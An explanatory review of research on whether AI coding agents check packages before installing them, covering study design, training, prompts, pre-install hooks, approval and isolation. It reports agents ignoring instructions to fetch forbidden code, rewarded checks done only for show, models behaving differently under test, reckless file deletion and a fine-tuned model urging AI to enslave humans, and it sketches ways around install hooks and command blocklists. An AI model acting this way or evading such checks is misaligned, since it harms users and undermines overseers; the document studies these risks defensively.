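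Several explanations can be true at once, so testing them in the same experiment is useful. Researchers could train some models on the original guides and others on the rewritten ones, then test both groups in careless and careful projects. If the rewritten guides helped only in careful projects, their effect would depend on the surrounding files, and testing either factor alone would give a misleading answer.

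### How many runs are enough

Suppose a model trained on ordinary guides installs a package unchecked in 30% of runs, and one trained on rewritten guides does so in 20%. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference, known as 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm if the models are really the same. A standard formula gives the number of runs for each model:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

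The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power, and *p* is the average of the two rates, 0.25. The calculation is:

*n* = [1.96 × √0.375 + 0.84 × √0.37]² / 0.1² = (1.200 + 0.511)² / 0.01 ≈ 293

MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, a published table, gives almost the same answer, 295.

The formula assumes that runs are independent, which is false if researchers repeat the same task. An agent that trusts a README in one run will probably trust it in the next, so ten runs on one README provide much less information than one run on each of ten READMEs. In some of Bagmar and Saraf's ten-run results, every run had the same outcome, so the later runs added very little.

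Medical researchers have the same problem when they study people in groups. *Randomized community trial on nosocomial infection control educational module for nurses*, a trial protocol from Yemen, corrects for the similarity of nurses who work in one hospital by multiplying the sample size by:

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

For agents, *m* is the number of runs per task. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if runs on the same task are no more alike than runs on different tasks, and 1 if runs on the same task always agree. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports ICCs from 0.304 to 0.774 on questions that require several steps and tools. With ten runs per task, ICCs in that range would raise the 293 runs per model to between about 1,100 and 2,300. A study that runs each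 of 293 tasks once needs no correction.

New tasks therefore improve precision more than repeated runs do. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, when results vary much more between tasks than between repeated runs of the same task, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks give a 68% smaller standard error than 400 runs on ten. Their correlations are for correct answers, so researchers would need a pilot study to estimate the correlation for unsafe installations.

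Ignoring the grouping can make a result look far more certain than it is. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage was about three times as large when the calculation accounted for the grouping. Miller also recommends giving both models the same tasks and comparing their results on each one. This usually reduces the number of runs needed, because the same tasks tend to be difficult for different models.

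A study that tests many habits also needs to correct for multiple comparisons. If researchers test 20 habits at the 5% significance level and none differs between the models, they should expect about one false positive. When Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied this kind of correction to a published ranking of nine language models, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were no longer statistically significant.

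Even thousands of runs would show only that these two models differ, not that the guides caused the difference. Training involves chance, such as the order in which the model sees its examples, so two models trained on identical data can also differ. Itzhak and colleagues therefore repeated each fine-tuning three times, and some biases changed substantially between repeats. An experiment on guides would need several models trained on each version of the corpus, which would probably cost far more than the runs.

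### Scoring checks from logs

An agent's own account is a poor measure of what it did. In 998 of the 2,114 trials in Shan's pre-registered audit, including the supplementary ones, the agent wrote in its closing summary that the software was not installed, although an installation command had run. Many of these summaries were probably accurate, since most of the commands failed. But malicious setup code can run before an installation fails, so a score based on the summaries would have missed the unsafe act of running the command.

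A log of commands and opened files avoids this problem if the researchers decide beforehand what counts as a check. They need to record at least whether the agent looked for evidence, whether it tested that evidence, and whether it did so before the first installation command. In four of Shan's trials, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a signature or similar file only after installing the software, and Shan rightly did not count these as checks.

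Some runs end before the agent installs anything. Excluding them can bias the result, because a cautious agent may run out of time while checking. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) handles a similar problem by reporting how repeatable scores are both for all runs and for genuine attempts alone. A study of installation habits could also report its rates both ways.

Logs also don't capture every check, because a model may recognise a misspelled package name from memory without running a command. Researchers can detect such checks by giving the agent two versions of each task, one with a sound package and one with a faulty one, and seeing whether it treats them differently.

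The sound versions also show when an agent checks unnecessarily. An agent that investigates everything would get a perfect score on a test with only faulty packages, but would waste its user's time in ordinary work. Suppose one agent checks 90% of both risky and routine installations, while another checks 60% of risky ones and 5% of routine ones. The first catches more faults, but only the second adjusts its checking to the risk. Researchers should report both rates and the time spent on checks.

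Researchers also need to define "unnecessary" before the test, because a check that finds nothing may still have been sensible. A reasonable definition would cover repeating a check on an unchanged file, or looking up a package whose source and exact contents the user has already approved. They also need to count refusals separately. In Shan's main study, agents declined to install unmodified projects in 53 of 384 trials. Some may have declined out of caution, but others may have given up because the container had no network access.

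### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, which could bias the results in either direction. It might check more carefully because its caution may be graded, or less carefully because a disposable container holds nothing worth protecting.

Test environments contain many clues that a model is being tested, such as a missing network connection, a password like `benchmark_pass` or a package that doesn't exist. These clues would matter less if they affected both models in a comparison equally, but post-training may make a model better at spotting tests. An agent could then look more careful after post-training even if its behaviour in ordinary work had not changed. Rewritten guides could have a similar effect if they all used the same wording and that wording also appeared in the test projects.

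Researchers could measure the problem by randomly varying the clues that the agent is being tested. Half the runs could use an obvious test project, and the other half a realistic one with the same planted fault, a working registry and believable file histories. If the agent checked installations more often in one half than in the other, the test itself would be influencing it. Searching the model's reasoning for mentions of a test is a weaker method, because a model can respond to a clue without mentioning it and some developers do not publish the reasoning. Researchers could also compare logs from users' ordinary sessions, collected with permission, but they would have to work out afterwards which installations had needed a check.

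## Whether training can teach agents to verify

A habit that is common in the training data may not persist through later training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour that earns high scores, even if it is rare in that data. *LEGO-RL* (2026) compares 420 of an agent's runs from the start of such training with 420 from the end. The agent reread a file it had edited in 73.6% of the earlier runs and 98.1% of the later ones, and it ran the project's tests in 85.0% and 93.6% respectively. In the later runs, it also opened about twice as many files before its first edit.

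These checks help an agent write a program that works, so training on working code should reinforce them. But some useful checks stayed rare. The agent reproduced a bug before trying to fix it in 6.7% of the early runs and 11.2% of the late ones.

Reinforcement learning also can't strengthen a behaviour that the model never shows. In Shan's audit, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a signature or similar evidence in 2.5% of its trials. At that rate, a model given eight attempts at a task would have an 18% chance of opening such evidence at least once (1 − 0.975⁸). No agent in the audit ever tested a signature, so training would have had no examples of testing to reward. Developers can provide those examples by first fine-tuning the model on demonstrations of the check.

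Post-training can teach a model to write like a human programmer and to check its work at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), reinforcement learning taught GPT-5-Codex to write code that closely mirrors human style and to run tests repeatedly until they pass.

### When a skipped check costs nothing

If the reward counts only working code, an agent gets no extra reward for looking up a package's publisher before installing it. GRPO, a common training method, compares each attempt's score with the average for its task, so it doesn't favour the lookup when attempts with and without it score the same.

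Adding security to the reward helps only if skipping the check causes trouble often enough during training. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, used this reward to train models to write secure code:

reward = 0.5 × function + 0.5 × security

Function is the share of ordinary tests that the program passes. Security is 0 if their system detects a violation and 1 otherwise.

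The same formula can illustrate installations. Suppose that checking catches every bad package but makes the agent run out of time in 4% of tasks, which scores 0 for function. An agent that skips the check always finishes, but it installs the bad package whenever there is one:

| Tasks with a bad package | Average reward for skipping | Average reward for checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.98 |
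| 2% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.98 |

In this example, training would discourage the check unless more than 4% of the tasks contained a bad package. Malicious packages are probably much rarer than that in ordinary work, so developers would have to plant them in the training tasks. But if they planted one in nearly every task, the agent might learn to investigate everything, including packages the user had already approved.

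*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) combined function and security in a similar weighted sum. The static analyser Bandit found no problems in its small evaluation, so the evaluation couldn't show whether the security term had made the code any safer.

### Fine-tuning on secure and insecure pairs

Researchers have much more experience training models to write secure code than training them to act safely. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeCoder, an influential early method. It uses pairs of programs that do the same job, one secure and one insecure.

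The researchers found these pairs in programmers' corrections. They searched 145 million changes on GitHub for signs of a security fix and kept those where the static analyser CodeQL found a weakness before the change and none after it. After balancing and cleaning, 465 pairs remained. Adding an earlier collection brought the total to 1,268 examples covering 25 types of weakness.

In one pair, the secure program creates a 2,048-bit RSA key and the insecure one a 1,024-bit key. Training raises the probability of "2048" and lowers that of "1024", and ignores the parts that the two programs share. For an insecure token to which the model gives probability *P*, the penalty is:

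penalty = −log(1 − *P*)

The penalty is 0.92 if the model gives "1024" a probability of 0.6, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.1. The researchers mixed this training with a larger set of ordinary instructions and answers so that the model would not lose its other abilities.

The SafeCoder study tested six models with up to 7 billion parameters. With ordinary instruction training, 59% to 70% of the models' programs were secure, compared with 89% to 93% when the training included SafeCoder. For CodeLlama-7B, SafeCoder raised the rate from 66.6% to 91.2% and barely changed the score on a standard programming test (35.9%, compared with 36.8% without it). About a thousand examples were therefore enough to override much of what these models had learned from insecure public code, at least for the weaknesses in the training set.

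SafeCoder made little consistent difference on weaknesses left out of its training. Mistral-7B improved from 57.7% to 67.4%, but StarCoder-1B fell from 61.4% to 57.4%, and two other models hardly changed. The models seem to have learned particular fixes, since learning to reason about possible attacks should have improved their results on these weaknesses too.

The 90% figure also makes SafeCoder look better than it is, because He, Vero and colleagues measured security and programming ability on different tasks. A program can pass a security scan because it does nothing useful. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) audited SafeCoder and two similar methods and found that 37% to 60% of the supposedly secure programs did not work. Static analysers overstated security by a factor of 7 to 21. With adversarial prompts, which are harsher than ordinary requests,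 only 3% to 17% of programs were both secure and functional.

CodeQL, which graded SafeCoder's output, can also miss many vulnerabilities. In a comparison by Le and colleagues on another benchmark, it detected about a third of the insecure cases and wrongly flagged 18% of the secure ones.

Fine-tuning also works on newer models. Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, using 54 examples for each programming language. This removed more weaknesses than any of the three prompting methods they tried. But some fixes introduced new weaknesses, often in code the model had added to validate input. The training examples covered the same ten scenarios as the test, so we can infer little from the result about how the models would handle an unfamiliar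 weakness.

### Subtracting an insecure habit

Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, tried to remove insecure habits by arithmetic on a model's parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of a model to prefer secure programs and another to prefer insecure ones. Subtracting the original parameters from each copy gave two lists of changes, called task vectors. They then combined these with the original model:

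new model = original + secure vector − 1.5 × insecure vector

Suppose a parameter is 1.00 in the original model, 1.10 in the secure copy and 0.94 in the insecure copy. The secure vector is 0.10 and the insecure one is −0.06, so the new value is 1.00 + 0.10 + 0.09 = 1.19. The insecure copy is useful because it shows which direction to avoid.

Unlike the SafeCoder study, this one counted a program as a success only if it worked and CodeQL found no weakness in it. The method raised the success rate of all six models, by 2.1 to 36.0 percentage points, on 17 tasks whose types of weakness appeared in the training data. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B improved most, from 60.0% to 96.0%, and the share of its programs that worked also rose, from 81.2% to 97.2%. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B gained only 2.1 points, and SafeCoder did better on that model. The researchers chose the factor of 1.5 after comparing several values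 on these same 17 tasks, so the gains would probably be somewhat smaller on new tasks.

They also report gains of 2.0 to 39.1 points on 12 tasks whose weakness types were absent from the training data. Much of this improvement comes from programs working more often, rather than from the generalisation that SafeCoder lacked. The 7B Qwen model again gained most, from 36.7% to 75.8%. Its share of working programs rose from 41.7% to 80.8%, while the security rate among working programs rose only from 88.0% to 93.8%. For the 3B Qwen model, that rate hardly changed (91.6% and 91.7%), so better programming explains almost all of its gain. Some other models did become more secure on these tasks, but 12 tasks are too few to show that any of them learned security in general.

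### Learning from attacks on running programs

A training method can avoid some of a static analyser's blind spots by running the code and attacking it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied this in *AuraForge* to agents that work in whole repositories. They started from past security fixes, removed the affected feature from each project and wrote a request to rebuild it that did not mention the risk. A language model then wrote tests to attack the finished feature. The researchers accepted a set of tests only if it distinguished the historical vulnerable version from the fixed one. This produced 679 tasks from 344 projects.

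They ran a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on the tasks and kept the runs that passed both the functional and the security tests. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on those runs. On 268 separate tasks, its results were:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Python: working | 12.9% | 28.0% |
| Python: working and secure | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript: working | 12.2% | 36.6% |
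| JavaScript and TypeScript: working and secure | 0% | 8.5% |

The model clearly became a better programmer, but it is less certain that it became more careful. The percentages correspond to about 4 secure programs among 34 working ones before training and 18 among 82 afterwards, a rise from 12% to 22% that could easily be chance. Much more capable models also often write code that works but is insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 84.4% of the Python tasks, but its solutions both worked and passed the security tests on only 21.5% of them.

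The quality of the tests affects what such training teaches. Security tests that programmers had written for their own fixes rejected 16.7% of the secure solutions, mostly because the tests required some detail of the original fix. The generated tests rejected 2.8%. A model rewarded for passing the programmers' tests would partly learn to imitate their fixes, even where another solution was just as safe.

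Wang, Zhao and colleagues used their tests to select examples and left reinforcement learning for later work. Le and colleagues based a reward on attacks in their system, FALCON. One model writes scripts that call a new program with hostile input. FALCON runs the scripts in isolation, records what the program does and applies fixed rules to detect a violation. It also rejects scripts that produce the suspicious behaviour themselves, because they would penalise a secure program.

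The researchers trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models with the half-and-half reward, changing only the source of the security score. They then measured how often the models' programs both worked and passed separate security tests:

| Source of the security score | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Model trained to rate security | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
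| FALCON and static analyser | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and rating model | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every version steadily improved on its own training reward. But when the 3B model trained with only the static analyser or only the rating model, its results on the separate tests eventually fell while its reward kept rising, so it was learning to earn a higher reward without writing better programs. This is good evidence that the choice of reward matters, since the researchers repeated each training run three times with different random seeds. However, the models are small, and FALCON reused the same prepared attacks throughout training, which could teach a model to resist those specific attacks.

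If training rewarded only security, a model could score well by writing an empty program, which is always safe. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) therefore reduces the reward when a program becomes much shorter or loses the structure of the model's earlier answer. Similarly, an agent rewarded only for safe installations could refuse to install anything, so it would also need a reward for finishing the task.

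### Training agents to act cautiously

None of this work trained an agent to check a package before installing it, and writing safer code does not prove that an agent will act more safely. The best evidence on actions comes from system cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models, but these mostly cover other risks.

OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when a user edited files while they were working. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by using a simulated user during reinforcement learning. The simulated user made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the agent earned a reward if it did not undo them. OpenAI also added instructions to the harness telling the agent to clarify such conflicts with the user, so any improvement in the finished product could come from either change.

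The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained these models to avoid overwriting users' work without the extra cautionary prompting that earlier models had received. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites and matched it on completing difficult tasks without overwriting anything. This suggests that training can largely replace a written reminder, at least for a risk that the developer has specifically trained the model to avoid.

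The same model was also more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted, including by taking actions nobody had requested, although OpenAI says the rates remained low. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes serious failures after the model's release. One developer said it had damaged a live database, and an investor who had given the agent full access to a Mac lost almost all the files on it. These reports can't show how often such failures happen, but they show that training against overwriting did not prevent every destructive command.

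Newer models may be more cautious. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests. But Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes acts recklessly or destructively.

Companies also train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in outside content such as a web page. On OpenAI's test of attacks through search results and other tools, the score rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

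Training against prompt injection may not make agents suspicious of bad install commands. A prompt injection is meant to divert the agent from its task, whereas the install command in a README is usually part of the task that the user set. Bagmar and Saraf's agents ignored an error message that recommended an undeclared package, but they often accepted an unfamiliar registry from the project's own files. Training against prompt injection could help to produce this pattern, since it teaches a model to distrust instructions in a program's output, but nobody has tested whether it did.

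OpenAI also trains its models to follow a policy on when to ask for confirmation before taking a risky action on a computer. That can prevent harm, but an agent that asks "Shall I install this package?" without looking it up leaves verification to a user who may approve the request automatically.

No published study appears to have trained an agent to verify packages and measured the result. Following the example of OpenAI's simulated user, researchers could build a simulated registry, put a few malicious packages in it and reward the agent for finishing the project without installing them. Testing the trained agent on a different kind of fault, such as a vulnerable package version, would show whether the training carried over to faults it had not practised on.

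### What insecure code implies about its author

Training a model on code may also change its behaviour well outside programming. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code and no warning. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and argued that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class. The code was the same in both cases, so training on insecure code can't be the whole cause.

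A possible explanation, known as the persona selection model, is that models adopt the character their training data implies. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text by many kinds of people, and later training selects which kind it resembles when it answers users. Someone who secretly gives a customer insecure code is probably malicious, while someone who supplies it for a class is probably a teacher. If the hypothesis is right, fine-tuning on examples of secretly supplied insecure code would make the malicious character more likely in every conversation.

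If the hypothesis is right, agents might inherit programmers' general habits as well as their particular mistakes. A model trained on thousands of hurried setup guides could come to act like a hurried programmer and skip checks that none of those guides mentioned. Careful examples in one area might likewise make an agent more careful in others, but SafeCoder's poor results on unfamiliar weaknesses give little support to this idea.

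However, the insecure code in the experiment may not represent ordinary carelessness. By one estimate, about a sixth of the examples gave every user on the machine full access to a file when nobody had asked for it. In another example, a health app loads patients' insurance details with a Python module whose documentation warns prominently against using it on untrusted data. If such code looks like sabotage, the experiment's findings may not apply to a corpus written by careless programmers.

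One reply to the objection is that programmers do all these things. They loosen permissions to get rid of an error message, and they build unsafe queries because the safe form takes more work. Careless programmers also far outnumber malicious ones, so a single insecure program is weak evidence of malice.

But every example in the dataset contained a vulnerability. Suppose that 1% of programmers are malicious and put a certain flaw in every program, while the others put it in one out of five. One flawed program raises the probability that its author is malicious from 1% to about 5%, and three in a row raise it to 56%. A dataset of only insecure code is therefore much stronger evidence of a malicious author than public code is, since most of the functions in Improta and colleagues' training set passed the scan. A fairer test would be to fine-tune one model on code with flaws at their natural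 rate and another on the same code with the flaws corrected, then compare how the two behave outside programming.

Even when every training example was insecure, the model gave malicious answers in only a minority of cases. Those answers are a good reason to test a model's wider behaviour after training it on insecure examples. But they are weak evidence that ordinary insecure code explains why agents install packages without checking them, because skipping the check is usually an omission and doesn't require a malicious character.

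### Checks performed for show

If developers reward checking, a model may learn to produce whatever the grader counts as a check. Suppose a reward adds 0.1 whenever an agent's log contains a command that tests a package's signature. The agent could earn it by running the command and then installing the package regardless of the result. If evaluators only counted these commands, the agent would look very careful.

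Agents already satisfy tests in unintended ways. Wang, Zhao and colleagues examined 5,174 runs in which agents had to rebuild a missing feature and were told not to retrieve the original code. The agent retrieved it anyway in 16% of the runs, mostly by searching the project's version history. One model did so in 40% of its runs. The researchers therefore removed the history and other copies of the code from their training tasks.

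The agents in those runs were not checking packages, but their shortcuts are a reason to worry about rewarding checks directly. A model that has learned to get high scores by any available means might verify packages only when the context suggests that someone will score the log, and its training results would still look excellent.

Developers can discourage agents from running a check and ignoring its result by rewarding the decision that follows the check. They could give the agent two versions of a project, one containing a package with a valid signature and the other a package with a forged one, that look the same until the agent tests the signature. The agent would earn the full reward only by installing the genuine package and refusing the forged one. An agent that ran the test but ignored the result would earn no more than one that guessed.

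Even then, a model may behave well only when it expects to be graded. An agent that has learned to verify should catch about as many faults in realistic projects, where nothing suggests it is being evaluated, as it did in training.

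## Whether prompts, tools and permissions can make agents verify

Most people who use a coding agent can't retrain its model, but they can tell the agent what to check, or change the software around it so that risky commands don't run without review.

### Telling an agent what to check

Bagmar and Saraf gave three OpenAI models in Codex CLI increasingly detailed security instructions. One test project hid an extra registry in its list of required packages, and another specified a vulnerable version of urllib3, a library for web requests. Each model attempted each combination five times, so every percentage covers 15 runs:

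| Instruction | Caught the hidden registry | Caught the vulnerable version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Be careful about security | 33% | 0% |
| Verify package names and sources | 87% | 0% |
| Treat registries other than PyPI as potentially dangerous | 93% | 0% |

The gain on the hidden registry is probably a little smaller than it looks, because the same models caught that fault in 9 of 30 runs of the main test without instruction. But a rise to 14 of 15 is too large to be chance.

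None of these instructions mentioned versions, and none made a model refuse the vulnerable version. One agent remarked that the version was "quite old" and installed it anyway. In a separate test, Bagmar and Saraf told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check every version against known flaws and not to install a vulnerable one without a warning. It refused in all 10 runs with this instruction and in 2 of 10 without it.

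The instruction did not say that this version of urllib3 had a flaw, so Sonnet must have recalled the flaw or looked it up. It could have done the same in the runs without the instruction, but usually didn't. The evidence comes from one model and one package version, but it fits the earlier finding that models could describe the flaws in versions they had installed without comment.

A general reminder about security therefore doesn't make a model use everything it knows about security. This limits prompts, because the user has to know which kinds of fault to name. People who already know that extra registries are risky probably need the agent's help least. A developer could put a long list of checks in the harness's standing instructions, but Bagmar and Saraf did not test whether agents reliably follow such a list. They also don't report how often the instructed agents reject a legitimate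 extra registry, such as PyTorch's.

Asking for a review afterwards also gets the model to apply security knowledge it didn't use during the task. In another test, Sonnet installed a malicious package from an unfamiliar registry in all 10 runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review and asked whether anything looked off, Sonnet identified the package every time and recommended removing it. The question hints that something is wrong, so the result may overstate how well a routine review would work. The review also came too late to stop the package's code from running.

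### Security hints for writing code

Hints have helped much less when agents write code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks from real Python projects. In each task, the agent has to write a feature that a human programmer once wrote with a vulnerability and later fixed. One set of tests checks whether the agent's version works, and another checks whether it has the old vulnerability.

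Their main prompt already included a general reminder about security. They then tried two stronger measures with Claude 4 Sonnet. In one, the agent first chose the likely weaknesses from a list and then wrote the feature with those in mind. In the other, the researchers told it exactly which type of weakness to avoid:

| Guidance | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
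| Agent picks likely weaknesses first | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Researchers name the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

The gains amount to five or six more secure solutions out of 186, which could partly be chance. When the agent picked the weaknesses itself, 13 fewer solutions worked. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent focused so much on security that it neglected some of what the feature had to do. The agent picked about seven types of weakness per task, when there was usually only one, and still missed the right type at least a third of the time.

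Naming the problem worked far better for the vulnerable package, probably because refusing an installation is a single decision. Avoiding a named weakness in code can require a detailed understanding of the program. In one SusVibes task, the agent had to write a password check for Django, a framework for building websites. Its code returned an answer immediately if an account had no usable password, so an attacker could time the responses and work out which usernames existed. The secure version does extra work in those cases so that every answer takes about the same time. An agent could know that response times can reveal information and still not notice the problem in this function.

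Longer instructions based on a model's own mistakes may work better. *SecureForge*, by Einstein and colleagues, automates the writing of a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request. The program collects ordinary coding requests that lead a model to write flawed code, then scans the code with Semgrep. Another model reads the reported flaws and revises the system prompt, and the program keeps revisions that reduce flaws. This costs about $150 per model.

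The resulting prompts reduced the share of programs with a flagged weakness by up to 48% on new requests and hardly changed the share that passed ordinary tests. Asking for secure code and naming the weaknesses had still left 23% of programs flagged. On 203 tasks adapted from real users' sessions, the share of programs that both passed the tests and had no flagged weakness rose by up to 13.5%.

These results look much better than those on SusVibes, but the test was easier. The models wrote single Python files in one attempt, and a language model wrote the ordinary tests. Semgrep both guided the revisions and graded the results, a weakness shared with Improta and colleagues' experiment. SusVibes instead checked security by running the code inside a large project. Together, the results suggest that detailed prompts can remove many recognisable flaws without making the code less likely to work,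 which short hints did not do on SusVibes. The harness may matter as much as the wording. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports that asking for production-ready code and using a security-hardened harness were the most effective measures it tested.

### A check before the command runs

A prompt leaves the decision to the model. A hook can make the decision in ordinary software, and Bagmar and Saraf wrote one of about 400 lines for Claude Code. It works as follows:

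1. The agent requests a command, and the harness passes it to the hook before running it.
2. If the command is not a pip installation, the hook allows it.
3. The hook compares each package name in the command with a list of popular packages, looking for a one-character difference, swapped letters or a changed hyphen. It also asks PyPI whether the package exists and whether it first appeared less than 30 days ago.
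4. The hook compares any registry address with a short list of trusted ones. It also opens the requirements files that the command uses and looks for addresses there.
5. It looks up each specified version in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities, and objects if the version has a flaw that a later release fixes.
6. If any check fails, the hook blocks the command and returns the reasons to the agent. Otherwise the harness runs it.

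The agent can then correct the command or ask the user. Timing is the main advantage over existing audit tools, which use much of the same information but run only after the package is on the machine.

The hook caught 10 of the 11 scenarios that Bagmar and Saraf tried. It missed the one in which an error message recommended an undeclared package, because that package exists on PyPI and looks ordinary. Without the hook, every agent had refused that package, but none had refused a vulnerable version, which the hook caught. This is a good reason to combine the hook with the agents' own judgment.

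Bagmar and Saraf built the hook for these scenarios and acknowledge that testing it on them does not show how it would handle others. The hook also can't inspect installations that don't use a pip command, such as `uv sync`, which installs the packages listed in a project's files.

The published outline of the hook suggests other ways around it. The hook allows any command that isn't a pip installation, so it would apparently allow `make setup` even if the build file then ran pip with an attacker's registry. It also accepts any address that contains a trusted one, such as `pypi.org.example.com`, which contains `pypi.org`. The outline may simplify the real program, but both gaps would be easy for an attacker to find.

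False alarms were rare in a first test. The name and source checks flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI, each because its name is one character away from another package's, as `tomli` is from `toml`. The share of installations flagged could differ, and the test leaves out two likely sources of extra alarms. The first is PyTorch's registry, which thousands of projects use but which is not on the hook's trusted list. The second is the version check, which would have stopped about one choice of version in 47, going by Singla and colleagues' figures for agents' pull requests. Those alarms would be correct, but some would concern flaws in parts of a package that the project never uses.

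With a hook like this, the harness verifies the packages. The agent may be no more careful than before, and would install the same packages if its user moved it to a harness without one.

### Asking the user to approve each command

Requiring approval lets a person decide whether each command runs. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, agree that this works if the user checks every command. They think most developers would eventually give in and choose "allow all", because constant checking removes the main benefit of an agent. They present this as an opinion and give no data.

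Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, but this figure, the best available, doesn't show how carefully they read them. To find out, researchers would have to plant harmful commands among ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones each user refuses.

Users are unlikely to read approval requests carefully when there are so many. Agents in Kozak and colleagues' setup tasks averaged 27 actions per run, so a user who ran ten such tasks in a day and approved every action would answer 270 requests.

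Even a careful user can approve a harmful command if the approval prompt doesn't show what makes it harmful. `pip install -r requirements.txt` looks harmless, but the file may point pip to an attacker's registry. Bagmar and Saraf recommend that harnesses show the contents of such files and flag any extra registry before asking for approval. This would help most if the harness asked about installations and ran routine commands without asking, since people are more likely to read prompts they rarely see.

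A second model could also review the commands, as Claude Code now does by default for most users. Vyskočil and colleagues object that an attacker who can trick one model may be able to trick two. That objection is fair if both models read the same misleading README. A reviewer that sees only the command and facts from the registry would be harder to mislead that way, but Vyskočil and colleagues did not test either arrangement.

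They are also sceptical of lists of forbidden commands, because agents find ways around them. They mention reports of agents that could not use the `git` command and reached the same functions through a Python script, which an agent might do simply to finish its task. Agents could bypass the installation hook in the same way, since an agent that can write and run a script can also install a package from one.

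### Keeping passwords and other machines out of reach

Isolation limits the damage when every check has failed. Vyskočil and colleagues treat the agent and all the code it writes as untrusted. Their system, Terok, runs the agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. The agent can work there without asking permission, while the user's other projects and passwords stay outside.

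When an agent loaded Bagmar and Saraf's test package, the package sent the names of the machine's environment variables to the researchers' server. A real attacker would have taken the values too, and developers often keep passwords and access keys there. In a container without any keys, the same code would still run, but there would be little for it to steal.

The key for the model provider's service is difficult to remove from the container because the agent needs it to make requests, but malicious code in the container could steal it. Vyskočil and colleagues conclude that the key must stay hidden even from the agent. A common solution is to send the agent's requests through a second program, which runs outside the container and adds the key.

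Restricting the network also helps, but cutting it off completely, as Shan did, would stop the agent from looking up a publisher. Letting the container reach only approved registries and a few information services would be better. An attacker's registry would then be unreachable whether its address came from a README, a requirements file or a build script, whereas the hook has to recognise the address in a command. The restriction would also make stolen data harder to send out, although attackers may be able to send it through an approved service.

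Isolation protects the developer's machine much better than it protects the finished program. If an agent adds a malicious package to a project inside a container, the package is still there when the developer runs the program elsewhere or releases it to customers. A flaw in a web server's code is just as dangerous to the server's users whether or not the agent wrote it in a container.

### Waiting before using a new release

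Attackers often depend on people installing a malicious release before anyone notices it. In 2026, malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to language models, had more than 119,000 downloads in under three hours, according to Bagmar and Saraf. An installer set to ignore releases less than a day old would not have downloaded those versions.

Some installers already offer such a setting, and making it the default would protect people and agents that don't turn it on themselves. The age check in Bagmar and Saraf's hook instead looks at when a package first appeared. It would flag newly registered names, such as the ones Hertz claimed from vendors' documentation, but not the malicious new releases of established packages like LiteLLM and axios.

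A delay works only if somebody finds the malicious release in the meantime. If almost everyone waited, fewer victims would raise the alarm, and detection would depend more on the companies and researchers who scan new releases. Some attacks would also outlast any reasonable delay. Partridge's misspelled `ntlk` package, which was harmless, remained on PyPI for about seven months.

The measures would stop different faults. No published test appears to have compared them directly, but the likely results follow from how they work:

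| Fault | Pre-install hook | One-week delay | Only approved registries reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly registered misspelling | Blocks it | Blocks it for a week | Allows it |
| Malicious release of a trusted package | Allows it until a warning appears | Blocks it if someone finds it within a week | Allows it, but may prevent theft |
| Attacker's own registry | Blocks it if the hook sees the address | May allow it, because the attacker can falsify dates | Blocks it |
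| Version with a published flaw | Blocks it if a fixed release exists | Allows it | Allows it |

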